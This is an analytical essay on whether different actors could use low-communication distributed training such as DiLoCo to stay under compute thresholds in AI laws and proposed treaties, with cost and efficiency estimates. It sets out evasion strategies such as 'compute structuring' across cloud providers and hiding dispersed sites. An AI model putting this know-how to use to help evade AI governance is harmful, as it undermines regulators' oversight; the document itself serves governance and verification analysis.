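# Which actors could use distributed training to escape compute oversight

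## What compute oversight covers, and how splitting a training run could avoid it

Compute oversight means governing AI development through the specialised chips that train AI models, the data centres that house those chips, and the amount of computation that goes into a model. A government might require developers to report very large training runs, or chip owners to register very large collections of chips. Distributed training, in which a single coordinator trains one model across several distant sites, threatens both rules because each site can be small even when the whole run is very large. The seriousness of the threat depends on who splits the run, since states, large companies, well-funded groups outside government and volunteer collectives can obtain very different amounts of hardware, and different authorities, or none, watch them.

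### Why regulators look at chips

A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train it. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second and usually compared with that of Nvidia's H100 chip, so an "H100-equivalent" is any amount of hardware as fast as one H100. In a real training job, an H100 performs roughly 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 40% of its rated speed. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 29,000 for the same period.

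In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues argue that governments can regulate AI through chips. Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Sellers can refuse to ship chips, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. Chips can also be counted, and very few companies can make them. The researchers concede that controlling chips becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because each level of ability then takes less compute to reach. Some risky models also take relatively little compute to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations. A developer of such a model would not need to split the training run to avoid oversight.

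Compute rules can set two kinds of threshold. A training threshold is a total of FLOP above which a legal duty or ban applies to a model or its developer. A cluster threshold is an amount of hardware, in one place or one network, above which the owner must register or report it, whatever the chips are used for. The two work best together, because a regulator who does not know where the chips are must rely mostly on the developer's word for how much training took place. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold works only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are harmless. Distributed training makes the first condition less likely to hold, and better algorithms do the same to the second.

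### The thresholds and their status in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest compute threshold of any major law in force. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. The 2026 amendments to the Act left the figure unchanged, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, current to 27 July 2026. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. Article 51 also requires the Commission to revise the figure as technology advances. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and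 EU governments had urged an update, that the Commission had not committed to one, and that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months.

The main compute threshold in the United States is 10^26 FLOP. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists California's SB 53 among the laws already enacted. It requires developers who train models above 10^26 FLOP to meet transparency and incident-reporting rules, and bars them from misleading the public about catastrophic risk. Executive Order 14110 used the same threshold for a federal reporting duty, with a much lower one of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order took effect in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

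The strictest proposed limits come from a draft treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP upwards. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, roughly $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, would have to be in a declared and inspected facility. The paper acknowledges that the political will is missing, but its limits still matter because they would be the hardest to evade. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, only four of which give figures. Those four would ban training above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and regulate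 clusters above thresholds ranging from MIRI's 16 H100-equivalents to 10^18 FLOP per second, which is about 1,000 H100-equivalents.

The cluster threshold is set at 16 H100s because training a banned model on so few chips would take years. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using low-precision arithmetic at 50% of their rated speed, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At the more cautious rate of 4×10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, the times are 18 days and five years. This reasoning holds only if each unregistered set of 16 works alone. Twenty sets cooperating without any loss of efficiency would pass 10^24 FLOP in about three months, even at the cautious rate.

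### How separate sites train one model

Until recently, they could not usefully train a model together. A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts in small steps. At each step, the chips process a batch of data, calculate which direction to move each parameter to fit that data better (the gradient), and move it slightly that way. Large models are usually trained with data parallelism, in which several copies of the model process different batches and the chips pool their results after every step to keep the copies identical. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that this happens several times a second. Rahman puts the links inside a modern data centre at 400 gigabits per second or more, which is thousands of times faster than a home internet connection.

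Low-communication training gets round this by letting the copies drift apart for a while. Rahman traces the method to local SGD, which Stich analysed in 2019, and then to DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training), which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each participating site or group of machines is a node. One round of DiLoCo goes like this:

1. Every node starts with the same copy of the model, with parameters θ.
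2. Node *i* trains its copy alone, on its own share of the data, for H steps. It exchanges nothing with the others in this time, and ends up with parameters θ_i.
3. The node works out how far it has moved, Δ_i = θ − θ_i. Researchers call this a pseudo-gradient, because it does the job in the next step that a gradient does in ordinary training.
4. The nodes exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them. The shared model becomes θ_new = θ − η × (average of all Δ_i), where η sets the size of the step. If η is 1, θ_new is simply the average of the nodes' separate copies. DiLoCo also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds.
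5. Every node takes θ_new as its starting point, and the next round begins.

The nodes communicate once every H steps, so the traffic falls by a factor of H. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the reduction at up to 500-fold for methods of this family. Compression shrinks each message further. According to Rahman, the developers of Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters, compressed their updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. At two bytes per parameter, a full update for a model of that size is about 145 gigabytes and would take more than three hours to send over a 100-megabit line. Compressed 146-fold, it takes about 80 seconds. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version of the method, sends the parameters in portions while training continues, so the chips spend little time waiting.

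A split run needs more hardware than a colocated one (with all its chips in one place, on very fast links) to get the same result, because copies that train apart explore different solutions and averaging them wastes part of the work. Each node must also hold a whole copy of the model in memory, which limits the model's size unless several nodes share one copy, and sharing reduces efficiency further. When Rahman wrote in May 2026, the largest published run of the DiLoCo type was Covenant-72B, at 4.8×10^23 FLOP. That is about half the threshold in MIRI's proposed ban, a twentieth of the EU's and a two-hundredth of California's. Claims about split runs above those thresholds are therefore extrapolations from a method shown to work at a smaller scale.

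### Distributed, decentralised and structured runs

Writers often give the same name to two different uses of these methods, which Kryś and colleagues propose to distinguish. They use "distributed training" for runs across physically distant pools of compute with a central entity in charge, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They use "decentralised training" for runs on hardware that a community contributes, without a central coordinator, and cite INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters whose contributors' machines were on several continents. But a startup, Prime Intellect, was behind INTELLECT-1, and Kryś and colleagues grant that no training protocol had become fully decentralised when they wrote. Whether many independent parties supply the hardware is therefore a more dependable test than whether there is a central coordinator. Usage also varies in the wider debate, where both Transformer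 and Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a newsletter essay from late 2024, use "decentralized" for a single company training across its own data centres.

The difference matters because a distributed run has one responsible party, whom a regulator can question or fine, while a decentralised run may have hundreds of contributors and nobody who can switch it off. The motives also differ. Large companies spread their runs mainly because no single location can supply enough electricity. The biggest runs already drew well over 100 megawatts in 2025, and Kryś and colleagues cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Training across several sites is therefore normal for the largest developers and is not evidence of evasion.

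Compute structuring means evading oversight by dividing a training run into pieces that each stay below a reporting threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares it to the way money launderers break up a large payment so that no single transaction triggers a report. In the obvious version, a customer rents modest amounts of compute from several cloud providers, each of which sees an unremarkable job, and uses low-communication training to combine the jobs into one model. Know-your-customer checks, which require cloud providers to identify who is renting their chips, are vulnerable to this if they begin at a published amount of compute. Hyperdimensional argued that publishing such a figure gives evaders precise instructions, and that three or four chunks might be enough. Providers could look for the pattern in how much data a customer's machines exchange and with which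 addresses, but Kryś and colleagues expect this to be hard unless the providers share information with each other. INTELLECT-1's nodes synchronised only once every 38 minutes, which leaves little to notice, and an evader could lengthen or vary the interval. Kryś and colleagues leave open how likely anyone is to try compute structuring.

Splitting a run does not reduce its total compute, however. The EU threshold applies to cumulative computation wherever it happens, so the FLOP from ten sites are added together. MIRI's definition of a cluster covers chips that are "networked to perform workloads together" at any distance, so a ring of 16-chip nodes legally counts as one large unregistered cluster. A developer who splits a run to avoid either rule still breaks it, but is harder to catch. Splitting changes the legal position only where a rule counts compute separately for each facility or customer,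 as a know-your-customer threshold might.

### Unseen, uncovered or unpunished

An actor can be outside oversight in three ways, and splitting a run helps most with going undetected, which means that the authority does not know the run or the hardware exists. Satellite images and power grid records can reveal a single site with tens of thousands of chips, but not nodes of 16 chips. Rahman adds that even an inspector who found such a node might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger run. However, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own enough chips to train the most advanced models, even across many sites, so a government could track chip purchases instead of looking for sites.

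Developers may not need any technical workaround to escape a rule that relies on self-reporting. In November, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarised an open letter from civil society groups to EU leaders. The groups complain that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use. They want stricter enforcement, so they have reason to stress the gap. But if they are right, a company could understate the compute used in a run that took place entirely in one building.

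An uncovered actor is visible to the authorities, but no rule applies to it. Examples are a military project under a national security exemption, a developer in a country without an AI law, and a developer whose model stays just below a threshold. Such actors have little need for the secrecy that splitting a run could provide. However, coverage can be broader than a company expects. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that the EU Act may apply even to models a company never releases to the public.

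An actor can also break a rule with the authorities' knowledge and face few consequences. The EU has serious powers on paper, including fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Days before those powers took effect, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported how few people would do the evaluating. The EU's AI Office has started to act, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A state that openly defied a treaty might instead go unpunished because the other parties judged that stopping it was not worth it.

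### Four classes of actor

States, large AI firms, well-funded non-state groups (criminal, terrorist or extremist organisations) and volunteer collectives differ in which of these ways of avoiding oversight they can use. Their options depend on what hardware they can own, buy, rent, smuggle or borrow, and on who oversees them and how much power those overseers have to inspect and punish.

To escape oversight by splitting a training run, an actor needs both enough chips and a way to avoid notice. A criminal group may escape every regulator's notice but be unable to obtain a few hundred advanced chips, in which case DiLoCo would not help it. A large firm has many times that number, but regulators know the firm, and its auditors, suppliers and thousands of employees could reveal the run. A state may own the data centres and write the rules for them, so any reason it has to hide a run would come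 from other states. A volunteer collective usually recruits in public, so anyone who looks can find the run, though they may struggle to find a person who is legally answerable for it.

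## Three views on which actors gain most

Most researchers who have studied the question accept that a developer could split a large training run across many sites, but they disagree about who would gain by it. Some think splitting mainly helps actors weaker than states, because a state can exempt itself from the rules or hide a whole data centre (the exemption view). Others think states gain too, because a rival's satellites can pick out one enormous site but not twenty modest ones (the dispersal view). Others stress that splitting a run does not reduce the number of chips it needs, so small actors stay far behind and the few organisations with enough chips remain easy to identify (the scarcity view).

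The three views disagree largely about how a few quantities compare. Let N be the number of chips a run needs at a single site, C the number an actor can obtain without the authorities tracing them, and S the largest number it can hide at one site. If C and S are both at least N, the actor can train the model in one hidden building. If S is smaller than N, the actor has to split the run across sites, which takes kN chips, where k is greater than 1 because splitting wastes some of the work. The exemption view is that a capable state can hide all the chips it needs at one site (S ≥ N). The dispersal view is that even a state can't do this (S < N), but that it can obtain more than enough untraced chips for a split run (C > kN). The scarcity view is that almost all other actors can't obtain enough untraced chips even for a run at one site (C < N), and that splitting makes their shortage worse.

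### The exemption view

No single author makes the whole case for the exemption view. Several have supplied parts of it, which together give this argument:

1. A state writes its own laws and can leave its military and intelligence projects out of them, so only an agreement with other states could restrain it.
2. A state that signs such an agreement may decide to cheat, and it can hide a colocated site big enough for the run it wants.
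3. Splitting the run would take more hardware, more sites and more people, any of which might give the project away.
4. A state that wants to escape oversight therefore does better with one hidden data centre, and distributed training matters mainly to actors below the level of the state.

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), a hawkish American defence think tank, makes the bluntest claim that states would cheat. It argues that China favours arms control for AI because it intends to break the rules. In NIPP's view, the rule of law would make Americans comply, while the Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China had to. NIPP cites Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control as precedents. These bear on whether a state would cheat, but they don't show whether it could keep a large data centre secret.

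Suspicion of covert training applies to the United States as well as China. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superhuman AI until 2040. In an online discussion of it, one commenter argued that both governments could probably build covert projects with more compute and knowledge than any outsider. The commenter asked what would stop each government from secretly training superhuman AI if both also knew a very efficient way to do it.

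*How to Catch a GPU* could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents where a state actively conceals them, though it describes the upper end as difficult. A state that could hide even 10,000 H100s in one building would have little use for DiLoCo, because at 4×10^14 FLOP per second each, they would pass MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP in three days, the EU's 10^25 in a month and California's 10^26 in less than ten months.

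A state could also choose among several ways to hide a single site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. It concludes that only a well-resourced state could do so, that the project would be expensive and slow, and that underground sites or sites on land disguised as industrial facilities are more likely. Rahman, who focuses mainly on split runs, gives another reason to prefer a single site. He observes that a small team in one secure facility could in principle carry out a colocated run, whereas the number of people who might expose a split run grows with the number of sites.

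The argument is less convincing for the largest training runs. Rahman says nobody can hide a data centre big enough to train the most advanced models. A state's exemption from its own laws does not help, because it is hiding from its rivals, which have their own satellites.

The exemption view implies that states and other actors should be treated as separate problems. Efforts against states would focus on finding undeclared sites, using intelligence, short-notice inspections and the records of companies that supply data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests checking that declared data centres have no hidden rooms. Measures against splitting, such as know-your-customer checks, would be aimed at firms and private groups. The view would look much weaker if intelligence services repeatedly found colocated sites of around 10,000 chips that states had tried hard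 to hide. It would also look weaker if a state turned out to have split a covert run that it could have hidden in one place.

### The dispersal view

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, come closest to stating the dispersal view in full. They ask how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping to an agreement on AI, and they assume that any cheating would come from a well-resourced state. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

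1. Once an agreement bans large training runs, a state that still wants one will do it covertly, while other states look for large data centres.
2. Low-communication training lets smaller sites share the run, at an extra cost that a state can afford.
3. A state that has the chips can probably hide each of the smaller sites.
4. States therefore gain from distributed training, and inspectors who look only for large data centres will miss the project.

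In their example, a state puts 5,000 H100s in each of 20 data centres instead of 100,000 in one. They suppose, for illustration, that this adds 30% to the cost, which they think a state bent on cheating would willingly pay. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Around 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity above 10 megawatts, so a 6-megawatt site would not stand out by its power use. A state also has unusual sources of electricity. The United States Navy, for example, has at least 100 reactors, each of which can produce tens of megawatts of electricity or more.

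A state also has more control over its staff than a company does. Scher and Thiergart expect companies under domestic regulation to be more law-abiding than a cheating state and more likely to have whistleblowers. Rahman adds that a whistleblower programme run by one country cannot easily reach people inside another country's project. A government can also put its sites on military bases, where it has good reasons to refuse visitors. Scher and Thiergart advise against housing AI data centres in sensitive military facilities because it would make verification much harder.

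States might want to disperse their chips even without a treaty. Teague and colleagues note that any attempt to deter a rival from a dangerous AI project depends on knowing where the rival's chips are. MIRI's proposal would allow its members to go as far as destroying a violator's AI infrastructure. A government that feared sabotage or bombing would therefore have a reason to scatter its chips, even if its rival already knew about the project. According to Rahman, training with the newest form of DiLoCo can continue after losing some nodes.

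The main objection is that someone involved might talk. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes an operation with tens of thousands of nodes, each of which technicians must visit for installation and maintenance, and argues that no evader could be sure all of them would stay silent. Large training runs do need maintenance. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. In nodes of 16, the same chips would occupy 1,024 sites and, at the same rate, have nearly eight faults a day.

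But the objection depends heavily on the size of the nodes. MIRI means sites small enough to escape registration under its own treaty, whereas the state in Scher and Thiergart's scenario has only 20 sites, each of which breaks the registration rule and must go unnoticed. Even with very small nodes, the number of nodes depends on how much compute the evader wants to use for training. In Rahman's model, 10^24 FLOP takes two nodes of 16 H100s running for about two years, while 10^26 FLOP takes 4,706 such nodes. The risk that technicians will talk is therefore serious for a very large run on tiny nodes, and much smaller for 20 medium-sized sites behind military fences.

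Spreading a training run across many sites helps hide it only when small sites are much harder to find than large ones. Suppose a single large site has an even chance of staying secret for the whole run. If finding one site exposes the entire project, and the chances are independent, 20 smaller sites do better only if each has more than a 96.6% chance of staying secret. For 1,000 sites, the figure is 99.93%. These assumptions are unfavorable to the evader, since one discovered site may not lead to the rest.

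On this view, governments should track chips rather than rely on finding data centres. Scher and Thiergart point out that fewer than 20 fabrication plants are needed to make AI chips, so inspectors could count chips at the source and follow them to their owners. Most data centres have nothing to do with AI, and some hold a government's classified networks. They think a focus on data centres may be good enough for domestic regulation, where cheaters are less determined. The dispersal view would be much weaker if splitting a training run wasted far more than 30% of the hardware even across large, well-connected sites, or if a chip registry left no state with enough untracked chips to spread across sites. States would also have no need to split runs if they could hide 100,000 chips in one place.

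### The scarcity view

Kryś, Sharma and Egan argue that low-communication training changes how developers can use compute without reducing the amount they need. A fuller version of the argument, with help from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, and from Heim and Pilz's comments to Transformer, is this:

1. A split run needs at least as many chips as a colocated one.
2. Only a few organisations own enough chips for the most advanced models, or could buy them.
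3. Those organisations can adopt any improvement in split training themselves, so it does not help others to catch up.
4. Small actors therefore stay far behind, and governments can watch the actors who matter through their chips.

Kryś and colleagues expect the largest cloud and data-centre companies to keep their lead, partly because very fast memory often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, which puts good hardware out of most people's reach. They conclude that export controls on chips will stay relevant for the foreseeable future.

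According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest training runs on pooled hardware had, as of December 2025, used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the most advanced models. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the most advanced models, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that such projects can find enough hardware to do so this decade.

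The scarcity view used to depend on slow connections as well as scarce chips, but now it depends only on the shortage of chips. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told Transformer in 2025 that the internet was too slow and unreliable for training the most advanced models. Transformer also reported that secret sites would need large fibre-optic cables between them, which would be easy to spot during construction. But by December, Epoch AI had reviewed the newer methods and concluded that bandwidth was unlikely to limit such runs soon. Rahman's model also assumes only an ordinary 100-megabit connection.

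Some actors could partly overcome that shortage. Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of AI compute at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, and the largest data centres each hold around 300,000, or less than 2%. Many of the rest may sit idle for long periods. An actor who could never gather 10,000 chips in one place might still borrow, rent or buy them in small lots, and splitting would let it use them together. Rahman notes that newer methods can also mix different kinds of chip, so an evader could add old, unregistered hardware to new, tracked hardware. For some actors, then, splitting increases C as well as the number of chips they need.

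A model that lags far behind the leaders can still be dangerous. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP can do serious harm, it remains dangerous even if others have trained models with a thousand times more. Scher and Thiergart calculate that, if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. Epoch AI acknowledges that pooled projects limit the scale of models that regulation can reach, at least where enforcement depends on large data centres. Kryś and colleagues think governments may not need to intervene, provided that decentralised AI stays well behind and defences are good enough.

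The scarcity view favours keeping export controls, watching chip purchases and asking cloud providers to share information about customers who rent a great deal of compute. It also implies that hunting for small nodes would be a poor use of inspectors' time. The view would be weaker if a pooled run came close to the leaders' compute, a buyer quietly collected tens of thousands of chips, or a model trained with little compute caused serious harm. Reinforcement learning could also weaken it. In this later stage of training, a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores, and the chips need to exchange updates less often. Transformer warns that a shift towards reinforcement learning could remove some of the large facilities and cables that make the leaders easy to watch.

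*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a much more sceptical view, Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing", which nobody could govern without total control of the world's computing infrastructure. The paper treats this as the strongest sceptical position in the literature, and accepts that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. On present evidence, Mueller's argument goes too far, because the supply of advanced chips is still concentrated enough for governments to monitor, wherever the owners later put the chips.

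### Where the views fit together

The exemption and scarcity views can be combined. If states have no need to split their training runs and small groups lack the chips, that leaves firms and wealthy private groups. Hyperdimensional comes close to this position. Its author does not worry much about OpenAI or another leading company concealing its compute use, but does worry about some other actor getting round the customer checks at American data centres. Rahman's model, in which a "well-resourced AI developer" keeps every site below the registration limit while a government actively looks for it, is also consistent with this position. The model does not specify whether the developer is a company, a criminal organisation or a front for a state.

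How much money a developer needs depends on the compute threshold. Rahman estimates that the hardware would cost $1.6 million for 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. Many start-ups and criminal organisations could afford the smallest sum, but only very large companies and states could afford the largest. The scarcity view therefore rules out almost everyone under California's law, but hardly anyone with money under a strict treaty.

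A commenter on MIRI's treaty asked what would prevent a Latin American drug cartel from building superhuman AI while everyone else had agreed to stop. MIRI compared the problem to keeping weapons of mass destruction out of the wrong hands. It said that governments would crack down on smuggled chips and that few people have the necessary skills. It granted that the problem was not trivial and that cartels were an interesting case.

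The exemption and dispersal views conflict only for runs of a certain size, so both could be right about the same government for runs of different sizes. One of Scher and Thiergart's 5,000-chip sites could pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about six days, and the EU's 10^25 in about two months. A state that can hide one such site can therefore break the treaty without splitting the run across sites. Reaching 10^26 would take the same site about 19 months, and splitting the run starts to look attractive. For anything much larger, a state must either hide a very big site or coordinate several smaller ones.

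The dispersal and scarcity views also agree that chips are the best thing to track, but they differ on whose chips a government can see. Following chip purchases, as Heim and Pilz propose, works when the buyers are companies that answer to a government that wants the information. It works less well when the buyer is another government, especially one that can make its own chips. MIRI acknowledges that China's emerging supply chain produces some notable AI chips.

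### What remains in dispute

The views make conflicting claims on five points.

1. The cost of splitting. Scher and Thiergart's example adds 30%. Epoch AI reports that going from one node to eight wastes as much as cutting the compute by a factor of 1.5, and extrapolates to a sixfold penalty at 10,000 nodes. The same rule gives a penalty of about 1.8 for 20 sites. A state could probably still pay that, but it would need 180,000 untracked chips to do the work of 100,000, which helps the exemption and scarcity views.

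2. How well a state can hide a large site. Rahman thinks that nobody can hide one big enough for the most advanced models, whereas *How to Catch a GPU* leaves the possibility open up to about 100,000 H100-equivalents. If Rahman is right, a state with large ambitions has to disperse.

3. Who can get chips. MIRI's guess is that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under its treaty. It matters who would have them. If one government held most of them, it could choose between a single hidden site and several. If thousands of owners had a few each, only a pooled project could put them to use.

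4. Who has a motive. NIPP takes it for granted that China would cheat. Scher and colleagues think that states will sign a strict agreement only when fear of AI is widespread, and expect that same fear to produce whistleblowers. Yet a government that feared AI might fear a rival's covert project even more. Firms face a duller calculation, since splitting a run costs more and Rahman considers the extra expense economically unpalatable at present. That could change if regulation became a serious obstacle to training.

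5. Whether safeguards bind states. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes and chip registries as highly effective against non-state evaders and less effective against states. He thinks that no single tool would defeat a determined state, but that several together could make its project visible again. The exemption view depends on his being wrong about the combination, at least for colocated sites.

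## What a split run costs, and how much compute a model of concern needs

The added cost of splitting a run can price out only actors who could afford the same run at one site, so the single-site cost is the starting point. At 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, an H100 performs 1.44×10^18 FLOP in an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, which cost about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs a tenth as much, and a run of 10^26 FLOP costs ten times as much.

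Two dollars an hour for an H100 is now near the bottom of the market. One-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, by which time on-demand capacity had sold out, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), written for a company that rents out chips, put most on-demand prices at $2 to $7 in November and cited a market median of $3.39. Amazon charged $5.97 for chips reserved in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), a price survey last updated in October 2026.

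| Training compute | Chip-hours | At $2 | At $2.35 (one-year contract) | At $3.39 (median on demand) | At $5.97 (Amazon, reserved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.69 million | $1.4 million | $1.6 million | $2.4 million | $4.1 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | $14 million | $16 million | $24 million | $41 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | $139 million | $163 million | $235 million | $415 million |

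These costs cover only the final run. Staff, data and failed attempts cost extra, and an inexperienced developer would probably have more failures. The highest price here is three times the lowest, so an actor's choice of provider can affect its budget more than a moderate penalty for splitting the run.

### Why splitting wastes compute

Most of the waste comes from averaging copies of the model that have drifted apart. Rahman compares this to averaging the positions of two copies in parallel valleys, which may give a point on the hill between them. In his model, the long gaps between exchanges waste only 2% to 10% of the compute, and compressing the updates wastes about 1%. Averaging a great many copies wastes far more, reaching 85% in the worst cases.

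Small sites limit a model's size, which also wastes compute. A developer with a lot of compute can train a small model on more text, but the returns diminish. Under the usual guide, the "Chinchilla" rule (Hoffmann et al., 2022), a developer gets the best model for its compute with about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. Going far beyond that is called overtraining. The developer can instead spread one copy of the model over several sites, but the sites then have to exchange data constantly. *Agora* (2026), which describes a system for training over the internet at a scale of 8 billion parameters, reports that this gets easier as models grow, because training a larger model takes more computation for each byte sent. The paper draws on only two configurations and does not claim a scaling law.

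### How large the penalty is

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) provides the standard measurements. The researchers trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters both in the ordinary way and with DiLoCo, in which copies of the model exchanged updates every 30 steps. They then compared the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. With eight copies, the loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for the smallest model and 1.1% higher for the largest. With two copies, the largest model did very slightly better than with ordinary training. The researchers then trained models of 4 and 10 billion parameters with up to four copies, and the losses stayed within 0.3% of ordinary training. They did not try eight copies on any model larger than 2.4 billion parameters.

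Undoing even a 1.1% rise in loss takes a lot of compute. In the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, loss is proportional to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to N, compute grows with the square of N, so loss is proportional to C^−0.048, where C is compute. By that rule, it takes about 1.26 times the compute to undo a 1.1% rise and about 2.2 times to undo a 3.9% rise.

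Epoch AI derives its penalty of 1.5 times at eight nodes from these results. That number does not appear in the original paper but falls between the two figures above. Epoch AI gets its "naive" sixfold penalty at 10,000 nodes by multiplying by another 1.5 for every eightfold increase in nodes. The penalty is thus k = 1.5^(log₈ n), or roughly n^0.195, where n is the number of nodes. The 10,000-node estimate is an extrapolation to 1,250 times the largest number of copies used in the experiment.

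In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) trained models of 178 and 512 million parameters with up to 96 copies. They varied the optimiser, the rule that turns each gradient into a change in the parameters. At 96 copies, the larger model's loss rose by 12% with the standard optimiser, AdamW, and by 2.1% with a version of SPlus, the smallest rise of any optimiser tested. But SPlus is not the best optimiser for a single site. The best 96-copy run had a loss 3.9% higher than the lowest that any optimiser reached without splitting, which is the fairer comparison for a developer deciding whether to split.

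The table compares these results with Epoch AI's rule. Its last two columns convert the 512-million-parameter model's losses into compute, using the formula from Charles and colleagues. The conversion is rough because the two teams trained on different text.

| Copies | Epoch AI's rule | Standard optimiser, split and unsplit | Best split run against best unsplit run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
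| 16 | 1.7 times | 1.9 times | 1.3 times |
| 96 | 2.4 times | about 10 times | 2.2 times |
| 10,000 | 6 times | not tested | not tested |

Epoch AI's rule therefore looks about right for a handful of sites, but much too optimistic for a developer who runs 100 sites with standard tools. Scher and Thiergart's illustrative figure of 30% for 20 data centres looks reasonable for a developer who uses the best methods. The developer's skill matters more as the number of sites grows, but the better optimisers are public, so the advantage of knowing about them may not last.

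Two features of the experiment make the penalties larger than they would be in a large run. Belilovsky and colleagues kept the total amount of text per step fixed, so each of the 96 copies processed very little of it. The models were also small, and the penalty shrank as models grew. With 64 copies and the standard optimiser, loss rose by 11% for the smaller model and by about 9% for the larger. Nobody has published a test with dozens of copies at the size of a modern commercial model.

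Splitting a run can save compute for the very largest developers. In a tightly linked run, one broken chip can halt all the others. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports simulations of such failures. With 2.4 million chips, a single linked group spent 40% of its time on useful work, compared with 86% for 16 loosely connected groups. In real training runs of models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, training across eight groups produced models about as good as ordinary training did. The saving is much smaller at the scale of a plausible covert run, because a single group of 150,000 chips already did useful work 88% of the time in the simulations. But large firms still have a reason to improve these methods that has nothing to do with regulation, and everyone else can read the results.

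In a rough check, Epoch AI also found that INTELLECT-1 scored about the same on a combined capability index as a conventionally trained model that used a similar amount of compute at about the same time. This is only one comparison between two small models, but a severe loss of capability from distributed training should have shown up in it.

### What the hardware would cost

Rahman's estimates cover a much harder case than training across 20 large data centres. They assume sites within MIRI's 16-chip limit, 100-megabit links and up to two years of training. He counts the full price of buying the hardware, including servers and networking, but not electricity or staff.

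| Target, after losses from splitting | Hardware cost | Share of compute left after those losses | Unsplit compute for an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.6 million | 80% | 1.3×10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | $31 million | 37% | 6.4×10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | $3.8 billion | 39% | 2.1×10^25 FLOP |

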